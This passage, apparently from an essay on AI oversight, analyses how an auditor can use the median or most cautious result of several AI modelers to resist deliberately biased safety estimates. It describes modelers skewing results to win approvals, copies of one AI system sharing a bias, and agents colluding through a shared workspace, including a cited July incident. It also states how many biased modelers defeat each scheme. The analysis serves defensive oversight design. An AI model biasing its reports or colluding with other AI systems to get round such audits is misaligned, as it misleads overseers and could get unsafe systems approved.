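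The median and the average both reduce a small bias to a third. When everyone is honest, the median is slightly less precise, with a standard deviation of 0.67 spreads compared with 0.58 for the average. The median does better when one result is far off, which is the case the pooled test is worst at detecting.

Suppose again that approval requires a result one spread safer than the honest average, and that a modeler biases four high-stakes models by 2 spreads. If the auditor used only this modeler's results, between three and four of the systems would be approved on average. If the auditor instead took the median of this modeler's result and those of two honest modelers for each system, only about one would be approved on average. After subtracting the approvals that would happen by chance with honest models, the bias adds about 0.7 approvals instead of 2.7. If the modeler's gain is proportional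 to the number of extra approvals, the penalty needed to deter the bias at a detection probability of 19 percent falls from 4.4 to about 1.2 times the original gain.

Using three modelers for every question would triple the work. But the auditor could reserve the method for the 40 high-stakes questions, which would require 80 additional models. AI analysts are cheap, so this may cost much less than 80 deep reviews.

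### When the modelers share a bias

The limit of 0.56 spreads no longer holds if two of the three modelers are biased in the same direction, because both can report extreme results and the one honest estimate can't keep the median from moving with them. In the approval example, two modelers with a bias of 2 spreads would again get three of the four systems approved. If all three modelers share a bias, the median is off by the full amount of that bias.

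This can happen without any contact between the modelers, especially if they are copies of one AI system. As in other peer comparisons, the auditor should use different base models and could include a human modeler where the stakes justify the cost. It should also avoid choosing three modelers whose developers all gain from the same conclusion.

Modelers could also coordinate deliberately if they can communicate, as the agents in the July Hugging Face incident did. Modelers that share a workspace could agree on a result or copy one another's assumptions. The auditor should run them in separate environments and record every result before any modeler can see the others' results.

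The median of more modelers' results can tolerate more biased modelers. With five modelers, one extreme result moves the median by 0.30 spreads on average, and two move it by 0.85. Three biased modelers would control the median. Adding modelers helps only if their biases are reasonably independent, so five copies of the same system offer little more protection than three.

If a false approval would be far worse than a false rejection, the auditor can use the most cautious of the three results instead of the median. Two colluding modelers then can't make the final result look safer than the honest modeler's result. But when all three are honest, the final result is on average 0.85 spreads too cautious, which makes the estimated failure probability about two and a half times too high. Any one of the three could also block an approval by being too cautious, so the auditor would need a deep review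 to settle disputed cases.
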